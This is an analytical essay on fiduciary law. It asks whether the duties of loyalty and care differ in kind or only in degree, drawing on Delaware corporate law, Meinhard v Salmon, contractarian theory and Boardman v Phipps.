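| Decision | Expected loss | Share that liability would prevent | Saving | Expected cost of litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment | $4 million | 10% | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Response to a takeover bid that threatens the directors' jobs | $12 million | 20% | $2.4 million | $2 million |
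| Purchase of land from a director | $20 million | 50% | $10 million | $2 million |

Liability is not worth its cost for the investment, barely worth it for the takeover and clearly worth it for the land. The savings differ only in amount, but a company must either allow lawsuits or not, so the law can draw a sharp line at the point where liability starts to save more than it costs. Lawmakers can also apply this test to whole classes of decision. They may let companies waive liability for careless decisions because suing over them usually costs more than it saves, even though some careless decisions lose far more than some thefts.

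Spamann also finds intermediate cases in the law. Delaware courts apply an intermediate standard of review when directors resist a takeover that could cost them their positions. In the *Rural/Metro* litigation of 2014, a Delaware court found that two directors had breached the duty of loyalty on facts much like those of Trans Union, although one of them had a stronger conflict of interest than any Trans Union director. The court also hinted that it might have found against a third, who wanted to leave the board by a certain date. The judges in *Van Gorkom* had likewise remarked on Van Gorkom's approaching retirement. A fairly modest private interest may therefore be enough to turn a hurried sale from carelessness, for which a charter can waive liability, into disloyalty, for which it cannot.

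Other features of the law fit the spectrum less well. If liability should rise with the severity of the conflict, a mildly disloyal director should pay only part of the loss. Spamann acknowledges that Delaware law nominally makes her pay all of it, but notes that judges have considerable leeway in calculating damages. Courts can also order a disloyal fiduciary to disgorge profits when the principal has lost nothing, and a scale of losses does not explain this without further argument.

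The comparison of costs and benefits also does not explain why the statute forbids corporations to waive liability for disloyalty. It suggests that few shareholders would want such a waiver, but not that the law should refuse it to those who do. Delaware lets partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) remove the duty of loyalty altogether. A defender of the degree view could add that managers have a large say in drafting charters and that small investors seldom read them, but that argument also casts doubt on the waiver for carelessness. Spamann is reluctant to infer that the waiver is efficient merely because it is common, since some equally common features of executive pay appear to benefit managers at shareholders' expense.

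### Directors who are not out for themselves

Spamann assumes that directors and managers narrowly pursue their own interests and so need financial incentives. Some scholars, including Lynn Stout, have argued that outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company, are or should be altruistic. Spamann concedes that if they are right, his analysis does not apply to outside directors. But he replies that companies increasingly expect these directors to own shares, which may be a sign that money matters to them.

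That is weak evidence, because a company might adopt such a policy to reassure investors, and directors who would have been honest anyway can comply with it. But directors need not be wholly selfish or wholly altruistic. A director who would refuse any bribe may still not finish reading the board papers. Spamann's model could then be an accurate description of her reading habits without being evidence about her honesty.

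Spamann's assumption that every agent has the same motive matters most to those who think loyalty is a motive. Two directors might each be able to make money by steering a contract to a firm of her own. One declines because the damages she expects to pay exceed the profit, the other because she wants to serve the company, and she would have declined even if the damages had been zero. The two are indistinguishable in Spamann's model, where only the temptations and penalties vary. The model therefore cannot show that loyalty and care involve the same motive, since it assumes that they do. Someone who thinks loyalty is a motive can accept all of Spamann's calculations as advice on how to manage people who lack it.

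Suppose that Trans Union's outside directors wanted only the best price for the shareholders. No penalty could have improved their motives. The threat of a penalty might have prompted them to ask for a valuation, but a clear instruction to do so would have worked just as well. The duty of care still gives such directors useful guidance, while a duty to have the right motive requires only what they already have. If we don't assume that directors are self-interested, the two duties no longer look like stronger and weaker versions of the same incentive.

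Spamann considers defining disloyalty this way, by the director's state of mind instead of the extent of the conflict, but objects that courts can rarely observe a state of mind. Delaware's judges admit that they cannot know directors' motives directly and have to rely partly on objective facts. This is a good reason to expect mistakes from a test of motive, but it does not make a bad motive the same thing as a large conflict. Because Spamann expects self-interest everywhere, he also warns judges against treating any expression of it as proof of disloyalty. But if loyalty is a motive, a director's admission that she put herself first is about the best evidence a court could have.

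### Effort, choice and the accuracy of courts

Engert and Goldlücke defend the business judgment rule with a different argument. The manager in their model first decides whether to make the effort to learn about a risky project, and then chooses between that project and a safe one that earns nothing. Suppose the risky project gains $30 million if it succeeds and loses $10 million if it fails. The shareholders want it whenever the chance of success is above 25 per cent. A manager on a fixed salary gains nothing from success, so any risk that a court will blame her for a failure makes her choose the safe project, even if the risky one has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding.

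Paying her in shares does not solve the problem. If she dislikes risk, owning shares already makes her too cautious, and liability makes her more so. Engert and Goldlücke conclude that in that case courts should penalise her only for failing to prepare, not for the choice itself. If she has options or bonuses that reward success more steeply, liability for a bad choice can help, but only if the court judges the project's prospects accurately enough. Below a certain level of accuracy, it is best to impose no liability.

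This result seems to contradict Spamann's claim that even a poor signal deserves some weight. Spamann (2015), in *Why Do Corporate Charters Waive Liability for Breach*, the slides of a talk, explains that Engert and Goldlücke assume a liable manager loses everything she can pay, whereas Spamann lets the company set damages at a small percentage of the loss. Engert and Goldlücke accept that the right cap on damages would make even a very noisy judgment useful, but they think courts would find it hard to fit the cap to each case and manager.

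They also trust the court's approach to Trans Union more than Spamann does. Their basic model assumes that a court can tell perfectly whether the manager prepared, but their results still hold if it can tell reasonably well. This supports punishing the directors for failing to prepare, but not for the price they chose. Spamann doubts that judges can work out what a busy board ought to have read. Boards that sell a company now routinely pay an investment bank for a "fairness opinion" on the price. He suggests that they may do this only because courts seem to require it. If so, the lack of an opinion is poor evidence of carelessness.

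Engert and Goldlücke model a manager who dislikes effort but has no private stake in either project. They write that the analysis "changes fundamentally" if she would benefit personally from one of them, a situation they identify with the duty of loyalty and leave to future work. This suggests a difference that economists could recognise without appealing to morality. A manager who skipped her reading may choose well once she does it, but one who wants the company to buy her land has a reason to choose badly however much she reads. A defender of the degree view can answer that the manager's interests differ from the company's in both cases. Even so, a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

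### Duties calibrated to the type of firm

Rhee tries to explain why the duty of care varies between types of firm. An ordinary agent must act with reasonable care. Partners and managers of LLCs breach the duty only through gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Company directors have the lightest duty, which is to avoid gross negligence in how they make decisions. According to Rhee, the standard should be more lenient when the people who could monitor are more remote, the work is more complex, liability could be far out of proportion to the fault, and owners can spread their risks across many investments. Large public companies typically meet all these conditions.

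Rhee argues that a manager whom nobody monitors needs a stricter rule against lying and stealing but a looser one for honest mistakes. A monitor helps honest managers by giving advice and catching errors. Without that help, they will make more mistakes through no fault of their own, and they will not accept the job on strict terms. The possibility that they would accept it for higher pay weakens this argument. If Rhee is right, the two standards are hard to place on a single scale, because weaker monitoring calls for tightening one and loosening the other.

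Rhee sees a single rule behind these differences, which is that the law always seeks the best balance between the owners' risk of loss and the managers' risk of liability. But two duties can serve the same purpose and still differ in kind. His contrast between honest error and knowing wrongdoing also does not separate loyalty from care, since a knowing wrong can breach either duty.

The same misconduct can breach different duties in different types of firm. A company director who consciously ignores a known duty to act is acting in bad faith, which Delaware treats as a breach of loyalty, so no charter can excuse her. A partner who does the same thing breaches the duty of care. This supports Fischel and Bradley's suspicion that the boundary is partly artificial, at least for deliberate neglect. However, the ban on self-dealing does not vary between firms as the duty of care does, though one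 might expect it to if costs alone determined both duties. A defender of the view that the duties differ only in degree could reply that self-dealing is harmful and fairly easy to identify in every type of firm.

### Lighter review of conflicts since 2025

In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which relaxed judicial review of conflicts of interest. Before then, courts closely examined the fairness of a company's deals with its controlling shareholder unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved them. Either approval is now enough, except when the controlling shareholder takes the company private, which still requires both. A deal also can't be challenged over a director's or officer's interest in it if disinterested directors or shareholders approve it knowing the relevant facts. Directors who give this approval must act in good faith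 and without gross negligence, the standard that Trans Union's board failed to meet.

A shareholder argued in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* that the act unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's fiduciary cases. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the act in 2026, including its application to deals companies had made before it passed. The ruling concerned the legislature's powers, so it has little bearing on whether loyalty and care differ in kind.

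The act gives the degree view some support. Its backers argued that litigation over conflicts had become too costly and was driving companies to incorporate in other states. If lawmakers reduce the review of conflicts when it costs too much, they are treating loyalty much as Spamann's spectrum would predict. But this shows only that lawmakers consider cost when deciding how to enforce loyalty. A police force also considers cost when it divides officers between burglary and speeding, and that doesn't mean the two offences differ only in degree.

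The act protects conflicted deals through approval by people who have no conflict and know the relevant facts, which fits the categorical view better. The duty of loyalty has long allowed principals to authorise conflicts, and the act makes it easier for directors or a group of shareholders to do so on the company's behalf. Trans Union's board needed to know what the company was worth rather than to get permission, and a vote by other disinterested people who knew as little would not have helped. Like section 102(b)(7), the act also distinguishes between the duties, protecting controlling shareholders from damages for breaches of the duty of care but not the duty of loyalty.

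## A hotel lease and the idea of loyalty as an unwritten contract term

Shareholders can read in a company's charter which claims against their directors they have given up, but business partners often write down much less. In a dispute between partners, a court must then decide what loyalty required. Easterbrook and Fischel think the court should ask what the partners would have agreed to. They apply this test to the New York Court of Appeals' *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), famous for describing loyalty as a matter of honour.

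### Twenty years on Fifth Avenue

In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol, at the corner of Fifth Avenue and 42nd Street in New York, and agreed to spend $200,000 converting it into shops and offices. Morton Meinhard, a wool merchant, agreed to pay half the cost of rebuilding and running it. He would receive 40 per cent of the net profits for five years and 50 per cent after that, and the two men would share any losses equally. The lease was in Salmon's name, and he alone had the power to manage the building. The venture lost money at first but eventually earned both men a good return.

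By the end of the lease the land belonged to Elbridge Gerry, who owned several neighbouring plots and wanted a tenant to redevelop the whole site. He approached investors in late 1921 without success. In January 1922, with less than four months of the lease left, he turned to Salmon. A company that Salmon owned signed a new lease on 25 January. It could run for up to 80 years, required a new $3 million building, and raised the rent from $55,000 a year to between $350,000 and $475,000. Salmon personally guaranteed the company's obligations until the building was finished and paid for. Meinhard heard nothing about this until February.

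Meinhard sued for a share of the new lease. According to *The Story of Meinhard v. Salmon*, both men could afford a long lawsuit. One hired John W. Davis, a former presidential candidate, and the other a former governor of New York. A referee gave Meinhard a quarter of the new lease, and an appeal court raised this to half. The Court of Appeals agreed by four votes to three, but let Salmon keep one extra share in the company so that he stayed in control. Meinhard also had to take on half the burdens.

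Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held fiduciaries to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". A punctilio is a fine point of correct conduct. The legal scholar Lawrence Mitchell, in an extract reproduced in Delaware Litigation's *Meinhard v. Salmon, a Seminal Opinion Analyzed* (2007), traces the word to the Italian Renaissance and ideas of chivalry. Cardozo did not accuse Salmon of fraud, and thought he had very likely believed in good faith that he could take the lease for himself. Salmon's fault was keeping quiet about an opportunity he received only because he managed the building, which left Meinhard no chance to compete for it. Cardozo did not decide whether Salmon could have kept the lease if he had told Meinhard and then outbid him.

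William Andrews, dissenting, wrote that the law is rigid with trustees, executors and guardians, even when they act in good faith. In looser relationships, courts look at the facts and require only fair dealing and scrupulous honesty. Salmon and Meinhard had agreed to work together for a limited purpose and a fixed time. The new lease covered more land on very different terms, so Andrews thought taking it was closer to buying out the landlord than to renewing the old lease.

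The two judges disagreed about whether loyalty has degrees. Cardozo said that its standard lacks "the fixed divisions of a graduated scale", while Andrews adjusted the standard to the relationship. But their disagreement has little bearing on the degree view, because neither judge compared loyalty with care. Cardozo also accepted that the required connection between an opportunity and the business was a matter of degree. He assumed that Salmon could have kept a lease on a building far away.

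### Two opinions and one imagined bargain

Easterbrook and Fischel set aside Cardozo's rhetoric because they want to explain what judges do, whatever reasons the judges give, and they observe that moralising is easy for a judge. They narrow the dispute from whether Salmon had to share the lease to whether he had to tell Meinhard about Gerry's proposal. They then treat each opinion as a view about what the two men would have agreed to in 1902 if they had bargained over the issue.

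On their reading, Cardozo added a term to the partners' agreement requiring Salmon to disclose the offer. He reasoned that Gerry would have approached both men if he had known that Meinhard was a partner, and that Meinhard might have made a better offer. Andrews thought the partners had agreed to continue only if they could renew the lease on much the same terms. The two judges therefore used the same method but disagreed about the result.

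Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that if Cardozo was not supplying a term the partners would have wanted, he was imposing one strict enough to make future partners negotiate. They illustrate this kind of rule with the case of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had promised to submit his writing about the agency for review. He published a book without doing so, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court made him hand over his profits. Submitting the manuscript would have been little trouble, while a leaked secret could have done more damage than he could ever pay for. An author who could lose all his profits has good reason to settle with the agency beforehand what he may publish, just as a managing partner who could lose half of a new lease has good reason to mention it to his partner.

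One reason Easterbrook and Fischel deny that fiduciary duties have a separate moral footing is that principals pay for any extra virtue courts demand, just as tenants would pay for the extra space if a court required every flat to have three bedrooms. They add that fiduciaries can usually get permission to do what would otherwise be forbidden. A trust document can allow the trustee to compete with the trust, and a client can hire a lawyer with a conflict of interest. They take this as a sign that the law serves the parties' own view of what is good for them.

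Their reading suits Andrews, who asked how far the partners' agreement extended, better than it suits Cardozo. Cardozo considered what Gerry would have done in 1922 if the partnership had been public, not what Salmon and Meinhard would have agreed to twenty years earlier. People designing an ideal bargain would also need to estimate whether Meinhard's chance had been worth much, but Cardozo refused to consider this because "a calculus of probabilities is beyond the science of the chancery".

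Easterbrook and Fischel can reply that their theory explains the result even if it does not describe Cardozo's thinking. But the result alone cannot show whether loyalty is a contract term, because other theories explain the same result. Hurt and Mitchell revisit the case in a collection of rewritten judgments, where Dalia Mitchell reaches Cardozo's conclusion through vulnerability theory.

### What would the partners have wanted?

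In 1902, Salmon and Meinhard could have agreed, for example, that Salmon could keep any later lease, that he had to disclose it so that both could bid, or that it would belong to both.

Disclosure could have left Salmon and Meinhard jointly worse off, even though it takes so little effort that it seems the obvious term to choose. If Salmon could get the site for $350,000 a year on his own, and a bidding war with Meinhard would raise the rent to $400,000, competition would cost the two men $50,000 a year between them, all of which would go to the landlord. Ideal negotiators who wanted to maximise their joint wealth would avoid such a term, although a chance to compete is the one thing Cardozo was sure that Salmon owed. A defender of the method could reply that disclosure would have led the partners to strike a deal instead of bidding against each other. Disclosure would then be a way to reach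 a sharing agreement, and the defender would still have to show that the partners would have wanted to share.

Having to share a new lease would weaken Salmon's incentive to look for new business. Suppose he could spend $60,000 worth of his time courting the landlord and raise the chance of winning a $1 million lease by 10 percentage points. The effort would have an expected value of $100,000, leaving the partners together $40,000 better off. Salmon would make the effort if he could keep the whole lease, but not if he had to give up half, because his expected share would then be only $50,000.

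Letting him keep the new lease for himself would create a different problem. Suppose he could raise his chance of winning it by 15 percentage points if he gave up a renewal of the old lease worth $200,000 to the partnership. He would gain $150,000 on average and lose his $100,000 share of the renewal, so he would do it, although the partners together would lose $50,000. If he had to share the new lease, his average gain would fall to $75,000, less than his $100,000 loss, and he would not give up the renewal.

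Sharing is slightly better on these figures. If the renewal had been worth only $100,000, giving it up would have been good for the partners jointly, and the right to keep the new lease would have been the better term. Nobody could have known the correct figures in 1902, and no court could have recovered them in 1928. Klass warns that gaps like these make it easy for theorists to tell "just-so stories" in which their favourite rule turns out to be the efficient one.

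The partners' written terms do not help much. After the first five years, Meinhard took half the profits although Salmon did all the work. Salmon may have accepted this because he expected to keep any later opportunities as his reward, or he may instead have agreed to devote his work entirely to the partnership. A court can choose between these explanations only if it already has a view on who was entitled to the new lease, so it cannot use the profit split to settle that question.

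The method is not circular in every case. It gave a clear answer for the father's trust without first assuming that the trustee owed loyalty. Klass gives another example, in which a tenant prepares to take advantage of an obscure clause that the landlord has probably forgotten. One can reasonably ask whether the two parties, when they signed the lease, would have wanted the tenant to have a duty to mention the clause. The method works best when one term is clearly cheaper than the alternatives, and in the hotel lease no term clearly is.

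Even experts in markets can disagree about the hypothetical bargain. In 1988 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ruled by three votes to two that a broker may not sell his own shares at, say, $20 while a customer's order to sell at $20 is still waiting, unless the customer has agreed. There was an economist on each side. Easterbrook and Fischel agree with the dissenters, because they think most brokers and customers would choose to permit the practice, and a ban would only add the cost of obtaining consent or raise the broker's charges. This is a plausible guess, but it assumes a customer who would rather pay less than have his order filled before the broker's.

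The claim that loyalty has no moral footing has another weakness, because it depends on the motives the theorist gives the imagined negotiators. If they care only about their own wealth, the theorist will never find that they valued loyalty for its own sake. If they do value it that way, the bargain contains a moral commitment from the start. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman, whom Klass quotes, calls the consent in such arguments "pure window-dressing". A theorist may have good reasons to base the law on welfare alone, but those reasons do not come from the partners' imaginary agreement.

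Loyalty may also differ from contract in how its duties develop over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that fiduciary duties can grow as the beneficiary becomes vulnerable in new ways, while contract law never imposes a new burden merely because circumstances have changed. Andrews held the partners to the limited venture they had planned, whereas Cardozo responded to the danger created when an unexpected landlord approached the managing partner alone. A contractarian can answer that ideal negotiators would have foreseen this danger and provided for it. But an imagined contract that covers every possible event can accommodate any duty a court imposes, so it no longer predicts much.

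### Power over somebody else's resources

Deborah DeMott argued in 1988 that fiduciary law had developed by analogy and did not fit into tidy categories. Her only generalization was that the law sometimes has to control one person's discretion because of features of his relationship with another. Easterbrook and Fischel object that this leaves her without a theory, and that only a theory can beat a theory. Their objection is fair if one wants to predict how courts will treat a new relationship, but it does not show that the contractual account is correct, since the law may simply be untidy.

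DeMott also cited a 1979 ruling, *Arnott v. American Oil*, which used fiduciary language to strengthen a franchisee's position. Easterbrook and Fischel reply that other courts soon limited or rejected it, and that within three years the same court was allowing competition between the parties to a franchise. These later rulings show that *Arnott* was a weak example, but they do not undermine DeMott's larger point about untidiness and may even support it.

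*The Critical Resource Theory of Fiduciary Duty* (Smith, 2002) offers a more definite alternative, defining a fiduciary as someone who acts on behalf of another person and exercises discretion over a "critical resource" belonging to that person. Neither a tenant nor an electrician is a fiduciary under this definition. A tenant has discretion over the landlord's property but does not act on the landlord's behalf. An electrician works for the householder and has access to her house, but does not exercise discretion over it in the relevant sense. Salmon meets both conditions because he ran the Bristol for both partners and chose how to use a lease in which Meinhard had a half interest.

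Smith prefers "resource" to "property" because fiduciaries also control things like confidential information. This change partly answers Easterbrook and Fischel, who had called the property theory of fiduciary duty wrong unless one treats property as "silly putty". It does not resolve the hardest question in Salmon's case, which is whether his duty covered the opportunity to obtain a new lease. Meinhard owned half of the old lease, but he owned half of that opportunity only if the duty covered it. Smith's theory therefore explains why Salmon was a fiduciary better than it explains how much he had to share, which is also hard to determine from the hypothetical bargain.

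Smith separates fiduciary duty from contract without giving it a moral foundation. He suggests that the law is justified because it deters fiduciaries from exploiting their position when ordinary damages would not be enough. Easterbrook and Fischel could accept much of this reasoning. Smith's account is a stronger challenge to the view that loyalty and care differ only in degree, because he treats only loyalty as distinctively fiduciary. Fiduciaries also owe care, but so do many other people. A driver, for example, must take care not to hit pedestrians but does not have to put their interests before his own. On Smith's account, Salmon had to be loyal because he had power over another person's resources, whereas a duty of care does not depend on such power. This is a reason to treat the duties as different in kind even if both exist to prevent losses.

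Klass asks whether agreeing to become a fiduciary makes the duties contractual. He compares fiduciaries with members of Congress, who take office voluntarily and thereby become subject to a law against taking bribes. They run for office to gain its powers, and the purpose of the law is not to give them a way to bind themselves. People make contracts, by contrast, partly to be bound, since each side makes its promise in return for the other's. An executor who agrees to distribute an estate looks more like the member of Congress. Salmon is harder to classify because he needed Meinhard's money, and a promise to manage the building honestly may well have been part of what Meinhard was paying for.

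### Signing the duty away

If loyalty is a contract term, one would expect the parties to be able to remove it. Delaware largely allows this for LLCs, whose operating agreements can remove every fiduciary duty but not the duty of good faith implied in every contract. That duty is much less demanding. Klass cites the contract theorist Daniel Markovits, who says that good faith lets people remain as self-interested as they were before the contract, as long as they respect its terms.

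Owners who want to remove or change a duty still have to say so clearly. William Gatz managed a Delaware LLC set up to develop a golf course on Long Island. He had a conflict of interest in a deal he made with the company, and the minority investors sued. The operating agreement required such deals to be on terms comparable to those unconnected parties would reach. Smith (2014) recounts in *Contractually Adopted Fiduciary Duty* that the trial judge, Leo Strine, found that Gatz had broken this clause and had also breached a duty of loyalty that applied to managers by default.

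In *Gatz Properties v. Auriga* (2012), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Gatz on the contract alone. It read the clause as adopting "entire fairness", the strict standard that courts use to review fiduciaries' conflicts of interest, and criticised Strine for discussing default duties when he did not need to. Gatz lost on either reading, but the decision left managers of other LLCs unsure whether they owed any loyalty when their agreement did not mention it. Owners might leave the duty out because they did not want it, or because they assumed the law would supply it. In 2013 the legislature confirmed that fiduciary duties apply unless the agreement provides otherwise.

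Smith thinks the court's idea of a "contractually adopted" fiduciary duty is confused. He argues that a duty is contractual if it comes from the words of a contract and fiduciary if it comes from the structure of the relationship. Under this rule, the clause in Gatz's agreement created a duty to deal on market terms, and Gatz's control of the company separately created a duty of loyalty. A contractarian would reply that people who set up a company with a powerful manager have chosen the duties that come with that structure. Both sides can explain the 2013 amendment, since Smith also accepts that parties may contract out of fiduciary duties.

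Whether a duty can be waived is a poor test of where it comes from. A boxer who enters the ring releases his opponent from the ordinary duty not to hit people, but that duty is not a contract term. Conversely, an employer cannot contract out of paying the minimum wage, although the wage is owed under a contract. Easterbrook and Fischel say that actual agreements always prevail over implied ones. According to Klass, they must then assume either that people judge their own interests better than courts do, or that people's choices deserve respect even when they judge badly.

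### The part that nobody can waive

Trust law allows less freedom than Delaware LLC law, since no clause can authorise a trustee to act in bad faith. Sitkoff, a contractarian in the economists' broad sense, explains this limit in economic terms.

He argues that the unwaivable core of fiduciary law has two functions. The first is to protect principals from terms they would not accept if they understood them. A father who signed a document letting the trustee cheat his daughter has almost certainly misread it, so a court helps him by ignoring the clause. The second is to keep legal categories distinct for everyone who has to deal with them. A trustee who could do whatever he liked with the money, even in bad faith, would in effect own it. Anyone who wants that result can make the trustee a gift instead of calling the arrangement a trust.

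The protective function fits the hypothetical bargain well, because it rests on the assumption that an informed principal would refuse the clause. But it means that the hypothetical agreement sometimes overrides the real one, which Easterbrook and Fischel deny. The second function departs further from the contract theory, because it takes account of banks, creditors and others who had no part in the bargain. Sitkoff therefore amends the economic theory. He keeps the idea that fiduciary law exists to control agency costs, but gives up the claim that all of its rules are terms the parties may rewrite.

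The core that cannot be waived also does not match the division between loyalty and care. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trust document can permit a trustee to buy trust property for himself, which would otherwise be a plain breach of loyalty. It cannot excuse him for reckless indifference to the beneficiary's interests, even if he gained nothing. Company law comes closer to matching the division, since a Delaware charter can waive damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Anyone who relies on the limits of waiver to show that loyalty is special has to explain why trust law also prevents waiver for some carelessness.

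### A contractarian who keeps loyalty and care apart

Larry Ribstein accepts the contract claim without the degree view, although the two often appear together. In *Fencing Fiduciary Duties*, he maintains that a person becomes a fiduciary only by contract, which includes agreeing to a relationship that carries fiduciary duties by law. He defines the fiduciary duty as one of unselfishness and distinguishes it from duties of care, good faith and fair dealing. Easterbrook and Fischel play down Cardozo's language, but Ribstein takes it as an accurate statement of what the duty demands. He counted 382 American cases that quoted the phrase about the punctilio of honour.

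Because this duty is so demanding, Ribstein would impose it only where an owner gives a manager open-ended power over property. Ordinary business depends on people pursuing their own interests, so a general duty of unselfishness would do more harm than good. An owner who can watch the manager's work and dismiss him may not need the duty's protection. Salmon fits the definition fairly well because he had sole control of the building, although he owned half of the venture.

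Ribstein prefers a duty of unselfishness to a duty not to harm the beneficiary for practical reasons. To prove harm, Meinhard would have had to show what he could have earned from a site he never had the chance to bid for, and a judge would have needed to understand the property business about as well as Salmon did. Meinhard could much more easily have shown that Salmon took the lease for himself without permission. Parties who find the rule too strict can contract out of it, but the manager then has to ask for the owner's consent, which reveals the conflict.

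Ribstein also argues that moral language in fiduciary law can show people when conduct deserves condemnation, and that the prospect of shame may restrain managers whom lawsuits would not reach. This works only if courts do not condemn every breach of contract. He thus allows a contractual duty to draw on people's moral attitudes, which goes further than Easterbrook and Fischel do. Galoob and Leib would still object that a bargain about conduct leaves out how a loyal person thinks.

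Ribstein's reason for separating the duties is less categorical than his definition of them. He says managers usually have enough self-interest to be reasonably careful, because customers and employers will punish carelessness, but the gains from self-dealing can outweigh those penalties. Fischel and Bradley reasoned similarly about managers who can take a fortune in one afternoon. Ann, who stays at home on full pay, is selfish in any ordinary sense, yet Ribstein's argument would usually rely on the labour market to punish her. He shows that a contractarian can treat loyalty and care as different requirements, but his case for enforcing them differently depends on how much a manager can gain and who else will punish the manager.

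## The honest agents who had to give up their profit

Ribstein favours a duty of unselfishness because a beneficiary can enforce it without proving harm. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor and one of his client's sons made money for a family trust and for themselves. The trust suffered no harm and nobody accused the two men of dishonesty, but the House of Lords made them give up their profit. If breaches of loyalty and care differ only in degree, it is odd that one of the best-known breaches of loyalty in English law left the principal better off.

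### The takeover of Lester & Harris

Charles Phipps, a Northampton manufacturer, died in 1944. He left his widow an annuity and the rest of his estate to his children, five-eighteenths to each of his three sons and three-eighteenths to his daughter. The estate included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a private textile company that was doing badly. By 1956 the trustees were the widow, who was over 80 and had dementia; the daughter, Mrs Noble; and an accountant, Wilfred Fox.

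In December 1956 the trust's solicitor, Thomas Boardman, and one of the sons, Tom Phipps, attended the company's annual meeting on the trustees' behalf and met a hostile board. They decided somebody friendly had to take control of the company. Fox refused to let the trust buy more shares "under any circumstances". The trust could hardly have bought them anyway. According to Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, the will did not allow it, the trust had no spare money, and a court was unlikely to authorise a speculative purchase. Boardman and Tom therefore bid for the shares themselves, with their own money and at their own risk.

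Boardman used his position to help the bid. According to Lord Denning in the Court of Appeal's *Phipps v Boardman* (1965), Boardman obtained the list of shareholders as solicitor to the trustees. He later told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust, and during their talks he obtained the company's detailed trading accounts. In decimal money, he and Tom eventually bought 2,925 shares at £3 and 19,061 at £4.50. They then sold the unprofitable parts of the business and paid shareholders £5.875 a share out of the proceeds.

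The trust received £47,000 and kept its 8,000 shares. Boardman and Tom received about £129,000 on shares that had cost them about £94,500. They also still owned those shares, which Hicks says were by then worth roughly half their cost. Their gain was therefore around £80,000, before expenses and ordinary dividends.

Tom's brother John began to ask questions when Boardman offered to buy his shares too, and in 1962 he sued. The trial judge, Richard Wilberforce, declared that Boardman and Tom held five-eighteenths of their 21,986 shares for John. He ordered an account of the profits and an inquiry into what the two men should receive for their "work and skill". The Court of Appeal agreed unanimously, and the House of Lords by three votes to two.

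John's share of an £80,000 gain would have been about £22,000 before any allowance for the work. Boardman's son told Hicks that the allowance may have been as much as 60 per cent of the net profit, though he admitted his memory was hazy. If the son was right, John received only about £9,000. He never took the shares themselves, because he would have had to repay what they cost.

Boardman had not acted in secret. Fox knew about the bid and said at the trial that he was "only too glad". Mrs Noble received a letter explaining that the offer was personal, but she wrote back to ask whether the trust would be paying. Nobody consulted the widow, who could not have understood, and at that stage nobody told John.

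### Looking for the loss

Under a theory based on agency costs, liability depends on some loss, and the trust seems to have suffered none. Without the bid, it would have kept a minority stake in a failing company and would not have gained its £47,000. On Spamann's spectrum of liability, the case looks like a poor candidate for a lawsuit.

An economist can look for a loss that might have happened. Suppose the trustees had changed their minds in 1957 and asked Boardman whether to apply to the court for power to buy the shares. He was already bidding for them, so he had a reason to advise against it, and the trustees could not easily have checked his advice. The application would probably have failed, but a trust with money and wider powers could lose a good purchase through such advice. A rule that forbids every solicitor in this position to bid may prevent enough bad advice to justify applying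 it to Boardman too.

This is a reasonable defence of a ban on conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why a solicitor who breaks the ban should hand over his profit rather than pay for any harm he caused, which here was none.

### A thief who gets caught one time in three

Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman offered an economic explanation in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991). As Easterbrook and Fischel summarise it, damages for carelessness usually equal the beneficiary's loss, because a fiduciary who expects to pay for that loss has a reason to take the right amount of care. Disloyalty is harder to detect, so damages equal to the loss would deter too little of it.

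Easterbrook and Fischel illustrate the problem with a thief who steals $100 and gets caught one time in three. If his only penalty is returning the money, he earns about $67 per theft on average. He breaks even if he has to pay $300 when caught, because a one-in-three chance of paying $300 costs him $100 on average. To deter theft, the penalty has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of being caught. Disgorgement takes away only the gain, so it deters theft only when detection is certain.

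Cooter and Freedman answer that the law also raises the chance of a successful claim, by treating the appearance of disloyalty as disloyalty. Suppose a solicitor can make £80,000 by exploiting a client. If the client has to prove a bad motive and succeeds one time in three, the penalty has to be £240,000 to cancel his expected gain. If she only has to prove that he made an unauthorised profit from his position, and succeeds nine times in ten, about £89,000 is enough. Disgorgement of £80,000 and an order to pay her legal costs would come close to that. The strict rule therefore removes much of the need for a multiplied penalty.

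On this explanation, Boardman's liability is a side effect of the courts' refusal to inquire into motives. That refusal makes some honest people liable, and the law accepts this in order to deter dishonest people who could have told a convincing story. The explanation suits the degree view because it assumes only that some breaches are harder to detect than others.

But carelessness can also be hard to detect. Fischel and Bradley thought that a company could check a manager's pay more easily than her effort. By this reasoning, Ann, who stays at home on full pay, should face a heavier penalty than Bill, who overpays himself, but the law does not impose one. Cooter and Freedman could reply that a conflict of interest leaves a visible sign, such as a contract or a share certificate, while idleness leaves only poor results. Careful managers also have poor results, so presuming guilt from them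 would punish many careful people. That is a good answer, but it means that the difference in remedies depends on the harm of wrongly condemning innocent people as well as on detectability.

### Why Easterbrook and Fischel were not persuaded

Easterbrook and Fischel doubted the economic explanation of disgorgement. They pointed out that many of the relationships on their list of fiduciaries carry only light sanctions, while some ordinary contract cases involve recovery of profits. If disgorgement and fiduciary duty so often occur separately, explaining one is not enough to explain the other.

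Easterbrook and Fischel also note that courts soften the remedy. Boardman and Tom received an allowance for their work, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that the penalty should exceed the gain. Easterbrook and Fischel think the allowance is sensible because it encourages agents to look for opportunities. A trustee who earns a flat fee or a percentage of the fund has little reason to spend two years pursuing a badly run textile company. If Boardman had expected to lose his whole profit, he might never have bid, and the trust would not have made its £47,000.

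Company law, they add, often lets managers keep substantial gains from deals in which they have an interest. Dissatisfied shareholders may be entitled only to the fair value of their shares, with no part of the gain from the deal. Delaware tried a more generous remedy in 1981 and soon gave it up. A severe penalty discourages good deals along with bad ones, so it can be better to tolerate some breaches than to lose the good deals.

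These objections weaken Cooter and Freedman's theory as a general account of fiduciary remedies, but they do less to explain *Boardman v Phipps*, where the court did order disgorgement and the deal was a good one.

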